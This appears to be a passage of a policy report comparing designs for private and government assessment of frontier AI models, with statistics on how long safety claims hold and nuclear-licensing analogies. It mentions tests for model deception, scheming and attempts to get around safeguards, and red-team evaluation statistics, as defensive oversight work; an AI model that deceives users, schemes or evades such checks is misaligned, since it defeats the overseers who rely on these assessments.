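The case for keeping technical staff inside the regulator rests on accident investigations, mainly of the 737 MAX. These investigations are detailed and draw on internal documents, but they can't show how often thinly staffed regulators delegate without harm. In-house technical staff are probably even more important for regulating AI, because a regulator that has never tested a model itself will have trouble knowing which parts of an assessment are too unusual to delegate.

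Delegation also seems to work better when the assessor applies a settled standard. The FAA's alternating weeks support this for finished aircraft, and the contrast between corporate bonds and mortgage securities suggests the same in finance. If the analogy to AI holds, private bodies could soon check whether a developer follows its own security procedures, but governments should be slower to let them decide whether a model would deceive its users.

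The PIP case is strong evidence that an assessor needs to look beyond the documents a company chooses to show. For AI, the assessor might do the equivalent of counting the gel by comparing a developer's computing records with the training runs it has declared, or by testing the model that customers actually use instead of a copy supplied for testing. These methods are also analogies, and a developer could evade them in ways an implant maker could not.

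Liability has the least evidence supporting it. The threat of damages should make assessors careful, but the first final awards against TÜV came almost 16 years after the fraud was discovered, and nobody has shown that the litigation improved later inspections.

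## Private assessors for frontier AI under public supervision

Three competing ways of using private assessors for frontier AI were under discussion in the United States in 2026. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single standards body that the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. The FRONTIER Act would have the government license several private auditors of AI developers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the White House Accord, each developer chooses and hires its own auditor.

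### Hassabis's standards body and the Treasury plan

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (Hassabis, July 2026) proposes a body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator that American brokers fund and the SEC supervises. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, including foreign models and models with public weights.

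Developers would at first share such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for cyber and biological capabilities, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help when a test involved national security. Once the testing protocol had proved "effective and robust", no one could deploy a model in the American market unless it had passed.

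Hassabis did not specify who would decide that the protocol works, or on what evidence. The voluntary stage may supply poor evidence, because a developer that expects a bad result can opt out. The first tests would also be easy to prepare for, since the body would consult the developers when designing them, though Hassabis wants the body to write its own secret tests later.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all praised the plan. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a stronger body, a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis told Axios he hoped to have his proposed body running before the end of the year, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

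The administration was already working on a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The proposal was meant to give developers more certainty after they had complained that the suspension of Fable 5 and the restrictions on GPT-5.6 were arbitrary. It was unclear which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for them, or what the SEC would do about OpenAI and Anthropic, which were privately held.

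In September Bessent recommended a different approach. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reported that he told a House committee the best guarantee of safety was to hold developers liable for what they build, and warned against letting the large laboratories capture their regulator. The White House announced the Accord later that month. The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* reported that in October the White House gave a task force under Clayton, the director of national intelligence, 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's responsibilities. That report is due in early February 2027, so Hassabis's body is very unlikely to be running by his target date, though the task force could revive the idea.

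### From regulatory markets to IVOs

The IVO descends from "regulatory markets", which Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. Clark was then OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic. Under their scheme, the government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It also licenses private regulators, and every company in the industry must hire one. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the outcome, and lose their licences if their clients fall short.

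Competition among private regulators might help regulation keep up with the technology, but it also lets companies look for the most lenient regulator. The government can guard against this by measuring results, such as the number of car accidents, but it cannot wait for a series of AI catastrophes to find out which regulator was too lenient. For frontier AI it would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

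The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* reports that Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted the idea under the name "independent verification organization" (IVO), and that there have been bills, studies and pilots from California to Connecticut. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law must register with a state agency, and an auditor can also apply for the higher status of IVO. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that neither law requires developers to have an audit, but an audit can reduce their legal liability for harm. This gives developers a reason to volunteer for audits, but also to prefer auditors who find few problems.

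An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law draws on SB 315 and on the laws of California and New York. It describes the annual audit as a test of compliance, which includes checking whether the developer has carried out its own safety framework.

A compliance audit can miss a serious weakness. If a developer promises in its framework to test its models for biological risks once a year and does so, it passes the audit, even if its models improve so quickly that a yearly test is nearly useless. To catch this, an assessor has to judge whether the framework itself is adequate.

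The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require both kinds of assessment. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would need a yearly compliance audit. One that has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The IVO would also assess models that the developer uses only internally.

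A new under secretary of commerce would license the IVOs. An applicant would submit its proposed tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and a plan for keeping the methods up to date. The under secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. The June draft had assigned licensing to CAISI, and industry objected to the draft's auditing and data-sharing rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

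The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO might therefore have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of an epidemic. The British committee that proposed a new regulator would leave such judgements to ministers, who answer to voters. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees an advantage in keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute because good practice will change. But Congress could set a limit on risk and still leave the tests to the IVOs.

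An IVO would report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months, and recommend corrections. It could not stop a model, and the Commerce Secretary could do so only if catastrophe was imminent, so a developer with weak safeguards might be able to continue for some time.

The licensing rules do give an IVO a strong reason to report problems. The under secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. Rating agencies before 2008 faced no comparable penalty. But the penalty depends on someone discovering that the safeguards were inadequate, and the bill leaves most of the detailed assessment to the IVOs.

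The timetable is another weakness. The largest developers would not have to retain an IVO until a year after the under secretary had licensed the first one with capacity to take a client. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

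- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

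The Accord imposes no legal duty. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Some of the companies were already taking some of these steps.

The signatories have since committed to hiring an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement that CNA quoted on 3 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then. The auditors may therefore start a month before the standards they will audit against are in place. That is probably harmless if they spend the month learning how the company works, but it makes the December date a poor measure of progress.

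This design has the least public supervision of the three. A company's board can act on the auditor's findings, but the Accord gives no public official the power to do so. The design already applies, though, and companies that have voluntarily hired an auditor may find it harder to argue that a compulsory audit would be unworkable.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

The three designs differ on most of the points that mattered in aviation, medical devices and finance:

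| | Hassabis's standards body | IVO under the FRONTIER Act | Auditor under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor | Nobody, since there is only one | The developer, from licensed organisations | The developer |
| Who pays | Mostly the industry as a whole | The developer that retains it | The developer |
| What it judges | Whether a model passes set tests | Whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate | Whether the developer's controls work |
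| Access to models | Voluntary, later a condition of deployment | A legal duty | Whatever the developer grants |
| Who can act on the findings | The developer; later, a model that fails stays off the market | The Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent | The developer's board |

One advantage of a single body is that a developer cannot leave it for a more lenient one. IVOs would compete for perhaps five very large clients, so losing one could ruin a small organisation. Congress could fix this by having the under secretary assign an IVO to each developer and pay it from a common fund. The Gujarat trial with pollution auditors suggests that IVOs would then report more honestly.

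But pooling the money does not remove the industry's influence. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, described five unsolved problems with a FINRA for AI: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST, so between them they know both secret and open government testing. On independence, they compare industry funding to the credit ratings that bond issuers paid for before 2008. They add that FINRA's majority of public governors is only a partial safeguard, because those governors' interests can shift.

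The proposal would split the work into three parts with separate funding. Funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for testing equipment that any assessor could use. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. For example, RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, could work with a civil liberties group.

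Keeping industry money out of standard-setting is probably the most valuable part of this arrangement. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, that whoever designs a benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, even if a public body publishes it. Other funding would be hard to find. Some of the largest donors to AI safety research have invested in Anthropic, so a strict ban on AI money might leave only public funding. People who write standards without running tests may also ask for things that nobody can measure, so standard-writers and testers would need to work closely despite their separate budgets.

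Legitimacy abroad is harder to secure. Nguyen and colleagues expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist letting an industry-funded American body judge international standards, and propose reserving seats for allied governments. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, thinks an independent system may be more readily accepted abroad than one run solely by the US government, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Both could be right, since foreign governments may distrust American companies and American officials alike. Seats for allies would help, but allied representatives could not see every classified finding.

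### Access, secrets and scarce testers

An independent assessor can evaluate only what it is allowed to see. Developers grant access model by model, under confidentiality agreements. Nguyen and colleagues want multi-year agreements that cover unreleased models and tie funding and access together, so that a developer cannot quietly withdraw either. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring the largest developers to give an IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. Developers could impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO would have to disclose any material limit on its access in its report, so the under secretary would know what the IVO had been unable to check.

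Hassabis's 30-day review, by contrast, starts only when a release is near, so it would not cover a model that a company kept for its own research.

Some findings would themselves be dangerous. Unlike a broker's accounts, a report showing how a model helped someone design a pathogen could be very useful to a foreign army. An assessor with early access to every developer's models would also be a major target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: a public rating, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for officials with clearance. A small group of cleared intelligence officials would tell assessors what it knew about real threats to help them design better tests, but would not write the tests itself.

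They want these rules in place before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set limits. The government's decision to keep the framework confidential this summer supports that worry. A single standards body could meet the security requirements most cheaply because it would need only one set of cleared staff and secure computers, while several IVOs would each need their own or have to share. An auditor under the Accord could check whether a company's controls worked as designed, but without access to intelligence, it might not recognise which of its findings mattered most.

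All three designs draw on the same small group of people who can test a frontier model, most of whom work for the developers. A private body could offer them better pay than the civil service, but some would expect to return to the developers later. California's new rules bar auditors from auditing anything they were responsible for at the company within the previous 12 months. Nguyen and colleagues would go further by making evaluation a career of its own, with scholarships for students who agree to serve. That would take years to produce experienced testers. In the meantime, splitting the available people among several IVOs could leave each with too few.

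More testers would not solve the measurement problem. Once models reach the top scores on a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them, and results often come without uncertainty estimates. A certificate for one version of a model is also weak evidence about the next. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend certifying a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of a model at a single point in time. That makes sense for a product that changes every few months, but after the PIP fraud it would be unwise to stop testing the models themselves.

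### Whether Congress can give a private body this power

Frazier accepts that there is a serious argument for delegating to private experts, because the government knows less about AI than the developers do, its rules change slowly, and its interventions can be arbitrary. But he argues that audited self-regulation has failed in recurring ways, and that its advocates may be overlooking constitutional barriers.

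The main barrier is a limit on giving government power to private parties. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a new coal law that let producers propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. In 2025 it allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because a federal agency kept the final say.

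Hassabis's voluntary stage raises little difficulty, since a developer can refuse to take part. Once passing became mandatory, a developer that failed could argue that a private body funded by its rivals had shut it out of the market, which would closely resemble the coal case of 1936. Congress could avoid this problem by letting a federal agency review the result and make the final decision. To review it properly, the agency would need staff who understood the tests, but one of the main reasons to delegate was to avoid having to hire them.

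Whether a private regulator is constitutional can depend on the details of its public supervision, as horse racing in the United States shows. Congress let a private authority write national safety rules for the sport, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held the arrangement unconstitutional because the Federal Trade Commission could not change those rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. Another appeals court then upheld the revised law, but judges later disagreed about whether the authority could also investigate and punish people.

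The FRONTIER Act is less vulnerable to a delegation challenge, since IVOs would only report and recommend, while the Commerce Department would license them and take any action. The Accord gives its auditors no legal power, so it raises no delegation question. However, its signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and competitors who do that may breach antitrust law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

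Congress could avoid the limits on private power by making the standards body part of the government, but the President would then have more control over it. Congress created a board to oversee company auditors and gave its members strong protection against dismissal, but the Supreme Court removed part of that protection in 2010. A private body could better resist the White House, but the agency with the final say over its decisions would still answer to the President.

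### The case for government testers

The effort to make private assessors trustworthy may be unnecessary, because governments could test frontier AI systems themselves. Governments usually use private assessors when there is too much work for officials. The US government, for example, uses them to check the security of the many cloud services its agencies buy. But Khan points out that there are only about five frontier developers, and argues that direct government testing could be quicker to set up, more independent, and closer to the classified information that only the government holds.

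A rough calculation supports this. Suppose five developers each release four frontier models a year, and each model needs three reviews, covering cyber, biological and scheming risks. If each review took as long as the one outsiders gave Gemini's safety case, about four months of one person's full-time work, the 60 reviews would keep 20 people busy all year. This leaves out the much larger job of running new tests, but Britain's AI Security Institute already employs several times as many specialists, so a government could hire enough people.

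The workload would be uneven, however. If all five developers released a model in the same month, finishing the 15 reviews within 30 days would take 60 people. Khan accepts that the volume may also grow as developers produce more versions and use more models internally. He thinks a mixture of government and private testing would be reasonable, much like the division Stein and colleagues recommended.

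Government testing is also still exposed to political pressure, which has already affected CAISI. And the government would be recruiting from the same companies as everyone else, usually at lower pay. Khan thinks the $100 million a year in the June draft would be spent mainly on scarce experts and classified computing facilities, because testing a finished model takes much less computing than training one.

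An agency with too few testers will miss deadlines, so the law has to specify what happens when it does. OpenAI's blueprint would make testing compulsory but would not let CAISI block a release. If CAISI ran out of time, even if the cause was a lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when the agency was most overloaded. Developers could unintentionally make this worse by releasing models at the same time to keep up with one another.

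The argument for a deadline is that an agency without one can block a model by doing nothing, without finding any danger or giving reasons. Meanwhile, a hospital or bank may be waiting for a model that would help it find flaws in its software. Hassabis's final stage has this weakness, because a model would stay off the market until it passed. A growing queue would also put assessors under pressure to pass models quickly. The FRONTIER Act requires continuing assessment and reports every six months instead of a deadline for each release, but a dangerous model could be in use for months before an IVO reported on it.

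Khan suggests either matching the agency's budget to the number of models it must evaluate or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. The extension is easier to put into law, since Congress cannot know how many models developers will release next year. It would work best if the agency could use it only once per model and had to tell the developer which tests remained. The developer would then know how long it had to wait, and the agency would have to disclose when a staff shortage was the only reason for the delay.

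## What it means for a safety claim to hold for a period

Deadlines and audit cycles determine how often an assessor has to act, but not how much risk people may face in total or over how many years. Someone who calls a model "safe for a year" might mean that its certificate lasts a year, that an accident is unlikely within the year, or that the evidence will remain valid for a year.

### Four periods

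A hypothetical example shows how these meanings differ. On 1 January 2027 a regulator gives a developer a one-year certificate that allows it to publish a model's weights, and the developer publishes them in March. The certificate lapses at the end of the year, so the developer may no longer distribute the weights, but thousands of people have already downloaded them. In 2034 someone uses a copy to help make a pathogen, and the disease circulates into the 2060s.

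| Period | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Validity period | The time after which an assessment lapses unless someone renews it | One year |
| Exposure period | The time over which the assessor adds up the probability of harm | Ten years, if the assessor expects people to use the copies for that long |
| Consequence horizon | How far into the future harms caused by today's decision count | Fifty years, if deaths in the 2060s are to count |
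| Evidence horizon | How far ahead the available evidence can support the claim | Perhaps 18 months |

The certificate was valid when the developer acted, so nobody broke a rule. If the regulator had considered only the probability of an accident in 2027, it would have left out the 2034 event. A ten-year exposure period would include that event, but most of the deaths would count only under a longer consequence horizon. A regulator can choose these three periods, but the evidence horizon depends on what testers and forecasters know.

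Buhl and colleagues sketched an imaginary safety case with a margin for later gains in capability. The margin covers one year of expected improvement from better prompting and from software built around the model, plus some further training. Once actual gains exceed it, the developer must write a new safety case. Exceeding the margin is therefore a trigger, an event that requires reassessment, and it ties the validity period to the evidence horizon instead of to a date. The sketch sets a yearly limit on catastrophic risk, which leaves the exposure period open.

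A low hourly failure rate can add up to a much higher chance of failure across a fleet over many years. Regulators often require that a critical aircraft system fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of flight. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that this amounts to about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

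### Adding up a constant risk

If an event has probability p in every year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − p)^T. The chance of at least one event in T years is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^T

When p is small and T is not too long, this is close to p multiplied by T. At p = 0.001, it is about 1% over ten years and 9.5% over a hundred.

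Risk accumulates each time an approval is renewed. Suppose a regulator approves a model for one year at a time, and each time correctly finds that the risk of an accident in the coming year is 0.001. Over ten approvals, the risk is about 0.01, the same as under a single ten-year approval. A regulator that wants to keep the risk over the whole decade below 0.001 has to keep each year's risk to about 0.0001.

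Risk also adds up across models. If five developers each had four models in use, and each model carried a 0.001 risk of an accident per year, the chance of at least one accident in ten years would be about 18% if the risks were independent. It could be at most 20%, the sum of the individual risks, even if they were not. An assessor who looks at one model at a time would miss this combined risk.

### When the risk grows

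The yearly risk may not stay constant, since people can find new ways to misuse a model. A simple way to represent growth is a hazard rate, the yearly rate at which an event is likely to occur if it has not occurred yet. Let the hazard rate start at h0 and grow exponentially, so that after t years it is h0·e^(gt). Adding it up from the start to year T gives the accumulated hazard:

h0(e^(gT) − 1)/g

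For small values this nearly equals the probability of an event. If a regulator sets a risk budget B, the most accumulated hazard it will accept, the budget runs out at:

T = ln(1 + gB/h0)/g

With a constant hazard, T is simply B/h0.

A hypothetical model has a starting hazard h0 of 0.0001 a year and a budget B of 0.001. If the hazard never changes, the budget lasts ten years. If the hazard doubles every six months, the growth rate g is about 1.386 a year and gB/h0 is 13.86. The natural logarithm of 14.86 is about 2.70, and dividing by 1.386 gives 1.9 years. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a model with a starting hazard ten times lower.

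| How the hazard changes | Budget lasts, starting at 0.0001 a year | Budget lasts, starting at 0.00001 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 years | 100 years |
| Doubles every year | 3.0 years | 6.1 years |
| Doubles every six months | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
| Doubles every three months | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |

If the hazard is constant, making the model ten times safer at release extends the period for which the safety claim holds by 90 years. If the hazard doubles every six months, the same improvement extends it by less than two years. An error in the growth rate can therefore matter more than a large error in the starting risk, yet tests before release mostly measure the starting risk. Annual renewal can also mislead. If the hazard doubles every six months, the first year uses about 0.0002 of the budget and the second about 0.0009, so an assessor who renewed on the first year's figure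 would underestimate the next year's risk by a factor of four.

These results depend on the hazard growing. No hazard can double forever, and the hazard may fall if defenders improve faster than attackers. If the hazard in the example halved every year, it would add up to only about 0.00014 over all time, and the budget would never run out.

### What renewal achieves

Renewal reduces risk if the regulator learns something from it and can then withdraw the model. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in a claim that a model's risk is 0.0001 a year, and thinks the risk is 0.01 a year if the claim is wrong. These numbers are also invented. The expected risk in the first year is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.001. The total over ten years then depends on what the reviews can do:

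- With no reviews, it is about 1%.
- If a review after one year is certain to expose a false claim, and the regulator then withdraws the model, it is about 0.2%.
- If each yearly review has only an even chance of exposing a false claim, it is about 0.3%.
- If the developer has published the weights, it stays near 1% however good the reviews are.

In the last case the regulator lacks recall power, which is the authority and practical ability to withdraw or restrict a system after release. If the regulator can recall a model, even mediocre reviews remove most of the avoidable risk.

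Most of the first year's risk in this example comes from the possibility that the claim is wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) makes the same calculation for critical systems such as aircraft. A safety argument might support a failure probability of one in a billion per flight but have a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case the probability could be as high as one in a thousand. The upper bound on the risk of the next flight is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Claiming one in a trillion instead would barely change that bound. In the early period, an assessor does more good by looking for errors in the argument than by asking for a lower claimed probability.

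A year without accidents is a poor substitute for a review. In the invented example, a model whose safety claim is false would still have a 99% chance of going a year without an accident, so such a year should lower the assessor's probability that the claim is false only from 10% to about 9.9%. To learn faster, the assessor needs to look at near misses, new attack methods and safeguards that failed without causing harm.

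### The limit on showing that failures are rare

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r failures a year. The chance of seeing no failure in n system-years (one system running for n years, or n systems for one year) is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n failure-free system-years, an assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 0.0001 a year from operation alone would take about 30,000 failure-free system-years.

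A pump manufacturer could show with 95% confidence that each pump's yearly risk of failure is at most about 1 in 10,000 by running 30,000 pumps for a year without a failure. An AI developer usually cannot do the same, because a claim about a model's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe covers all its copies together, so a year of worldwide use counts as one system-year. Counting requests instead of years does not help. If a model answers a billion requests without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on its catastrophe rate is three per billion requests. At that rate, the next billion requests would cause three catastrophes on average.

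Littlewood and Strigini reached a similarly discouraging result by another method. An observer who knows only that a program has run for a time t0 without failing should put the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing at t0/(t0 + t). After one year without failure, the chance of another is 50%, and the chance of ten more is about 9%. To be confident that the program will run much longer, the observer has to start with strong beliefs from some other source, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that those beliefs need a scientific basis.

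Also in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long the testing would take for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. Finding and fixing bugs did not shorten the work enough to make it feasible. In one example, a model of how software improves as engineers remove bugs implied that finding the last bug alone would take 340,000 years.

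Tests designed to provoke failures can provide stronger evidence than waiting for failures to occur. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 harmful prompts without a harmful answer are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence, and a widely used public test set has 520 prompts. For harms rarer than about one in 70,000 prompts, even 100,000 clean results would be weak evidence. But if an attack succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a harmful answer. These percentages are illustrative. To measure them for a catastrophic risk, an assessor would need models already known to be safe or unsafe, which are hard to find.

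Forecasting can also extend the evidence. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test query was to produce a dangerous response, and found that the highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they tried more queries. This let them predict behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Such forecasts help an assessor account for heavier use of the same model, but they don't address changes in how people use it.

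### Building up evidence in stages

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes an explanation of how aviation regulators can certify software that no one could test for long enough. Flight tests might provide 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of one type may eventually make 100 million or more. If careful development makes an assessor 99% confident that the software contains no dangerous fault, the chance of completing any number of flights without a dangerous failure is at least 99%, because software without such faults never fails dangerously. In case the software does contain a dangerous fault, the regulator needs confidence only that it will get through the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. Experience from those months then provides evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

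*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turned this idea into a method for self-driving vehicles. The method calculates a "confidence horizon", which is similar to the evidence horizon. It is the amount of future operation for which the evidence supports a chosen level of confidence that no accident will occur. If an assessor is 90% confident that a vehicle has no dangerous faults and wants 95% confidence that no accident will happen, the confidence horizon is about five times the accident-free operation so far. A fixed fleet that has run safely for two months can therefore run for about another ten months at that level of confidence.

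A record of safe operation supports a safety claim for less time when the fleet is growing. If vehicles join at a constant rate, a year of safe operation supports the claim for only about another year and a half. By the same arithmetic, if use doubled every six months, as it might for a popular AI model, this horizon would level off at about 1.3 years, however long the safe record. A regulator could lengthen the horizon by limiting how quickly use grows.

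The method depends heavily on initial confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues consider such confidence plausible for a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes when an obstacle is too close, but not generally for complex control systems that rely on machine learning. They suggest replacing "no faults" with a very low failure rate, which supports shorter predictions. Frontier models are even more complex, so an assessor would find it easier to justify initial confidence in a simple safeguard around the model than in the model itself.

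### When the system or its use changes

The 3/n rule assumes that the failure rate is constant, that failures are independent and that someone notices each one. A software update can change the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault may introduce a worse one, and that only long operation afterwards can show that it did not. Butler and Finelli note that if the rate varies over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing. The growing hazards in the table above would therefore be harder to verify than a constant one.

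A change of use can also invalidate an old record, even if the system stays the same. A self-driving car's safe record in summer is weak evidence that it will be safe in winter. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of a record survives the more favourable move from winter to summer, when the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In its numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios were worth only about 120 failure-free summer ones. The paper assumes the car does not change and leaves software updates to future work. A developer that releases a new model with new tools changes both the system and its use, so it should expect to keep even less of the old evidence.

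Poor records may also leave an assessor unsure what kinds of failures occurred. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that count a car's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to interpret them cautiously. An AI developer that reports only its total number of incidents would leave assessors with the same problem.

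Newer statistical methods relax some of these assumptions. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for estimating the chance that the next session will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen before. Testers can check the estimate as often as they like and stop once it is low enough, without weakening the statistical guarantee. The procedure can also correct for a known difference between the test tasks and the tasks users will bring. But it needs a fixed description of future use, and a developer cannot supply one for uses that people have not yet invented. A low chance per session can also add up to many failures. At one in a million, a service with a billion sessions a day could have about 1,000 failures of unseen kinds on its first day.

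## Time horizons in nuclear power, nuclear waste and offshore oil

Regulators of reactors, nuclear waste and oil platforms have long had to approve things that outlast the evidence about them. A reactor may run for 80 years, and its waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands. In most of these cases someone reviews the decision far more often than the safety claim's full reach would suggest:

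| Case | How long permission lasts | When someone must reassess it | How far ahead the safety claim reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor | 40 years, then renewals of up to 20 years | At each renewal, mainly for ageing | To the end of the licence |
| UK reactor | No fixed term | About every ten years, and after incidents | The next ten years, with a look at the plant's remaining life |
| Yucca Mountain waste repository | Regulators never licensed it | Not settled | 1 million years |
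| Waste Isolation Pilot Plant | Open-ended, but subject to recertification | Every five years | 10,000 years |
| UK offshore installation | No fixed term | At least every five years, and before a material change | The installation's working life |

### American reactor licences

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the US government license a commercial reactor for up to 40 years. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which issues the licences, Congress borrowed the renewable licence from the law on radio stations and chose 40 years because customers typically paid off a power plant through their bills in that time. Safety was not a factor in the choice, but the NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Renewal* notes that designers may later have built some components to last 40 years.

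An owner can renew a plant's operating licence for up to 20 years at a time, and the NRC's *Subsequent License Renewal Background* confirms that no rule limits the number of renewals. Almost every US plant now runs on a renewed licence, and several are licensed to run for 80 years.

A renewal review is much narrower than a new safety case. Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Updating Licensees' Renewal Process* (2013) explains that the owner must show how it will manage ageing in "passive" or "long-lived" parts, such as the reactor vessel, piping and steam generators. These parts show few signs of wear that an operator can easily monitor. A motor or a switch that is wearing out will usually fail a routine test, so the NRC leaves such parts to its ordinary inspections. The plant's other safety requirements carry over unchanged.

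Between licence renewals, NRC inspectors work at each plant, and the commission can order changes or a shutdown. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, it ordered every US plant to prepare for the loss of normal power and cooling, regardless of when the plant's licence expired.

Such powers help only if officials use them in time. In late 2001 the NRC suspected that the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had cracks in the nozzles on top of its vessel, because similar plants had them. Staff drafted a shutdown order but then agreed to let the owner keep the reactor running until February 2002. Soon afterwards, with 15 years left on the plant's licence, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

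### The proposal for 40-year renewals

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and reconsider how long a renewed licence should last. The commission responded on 1 July 2026 with a package that would raise the maximum renewal from 20 years to 40. A plant already approved to run for 80 years could then apply to run for 120.

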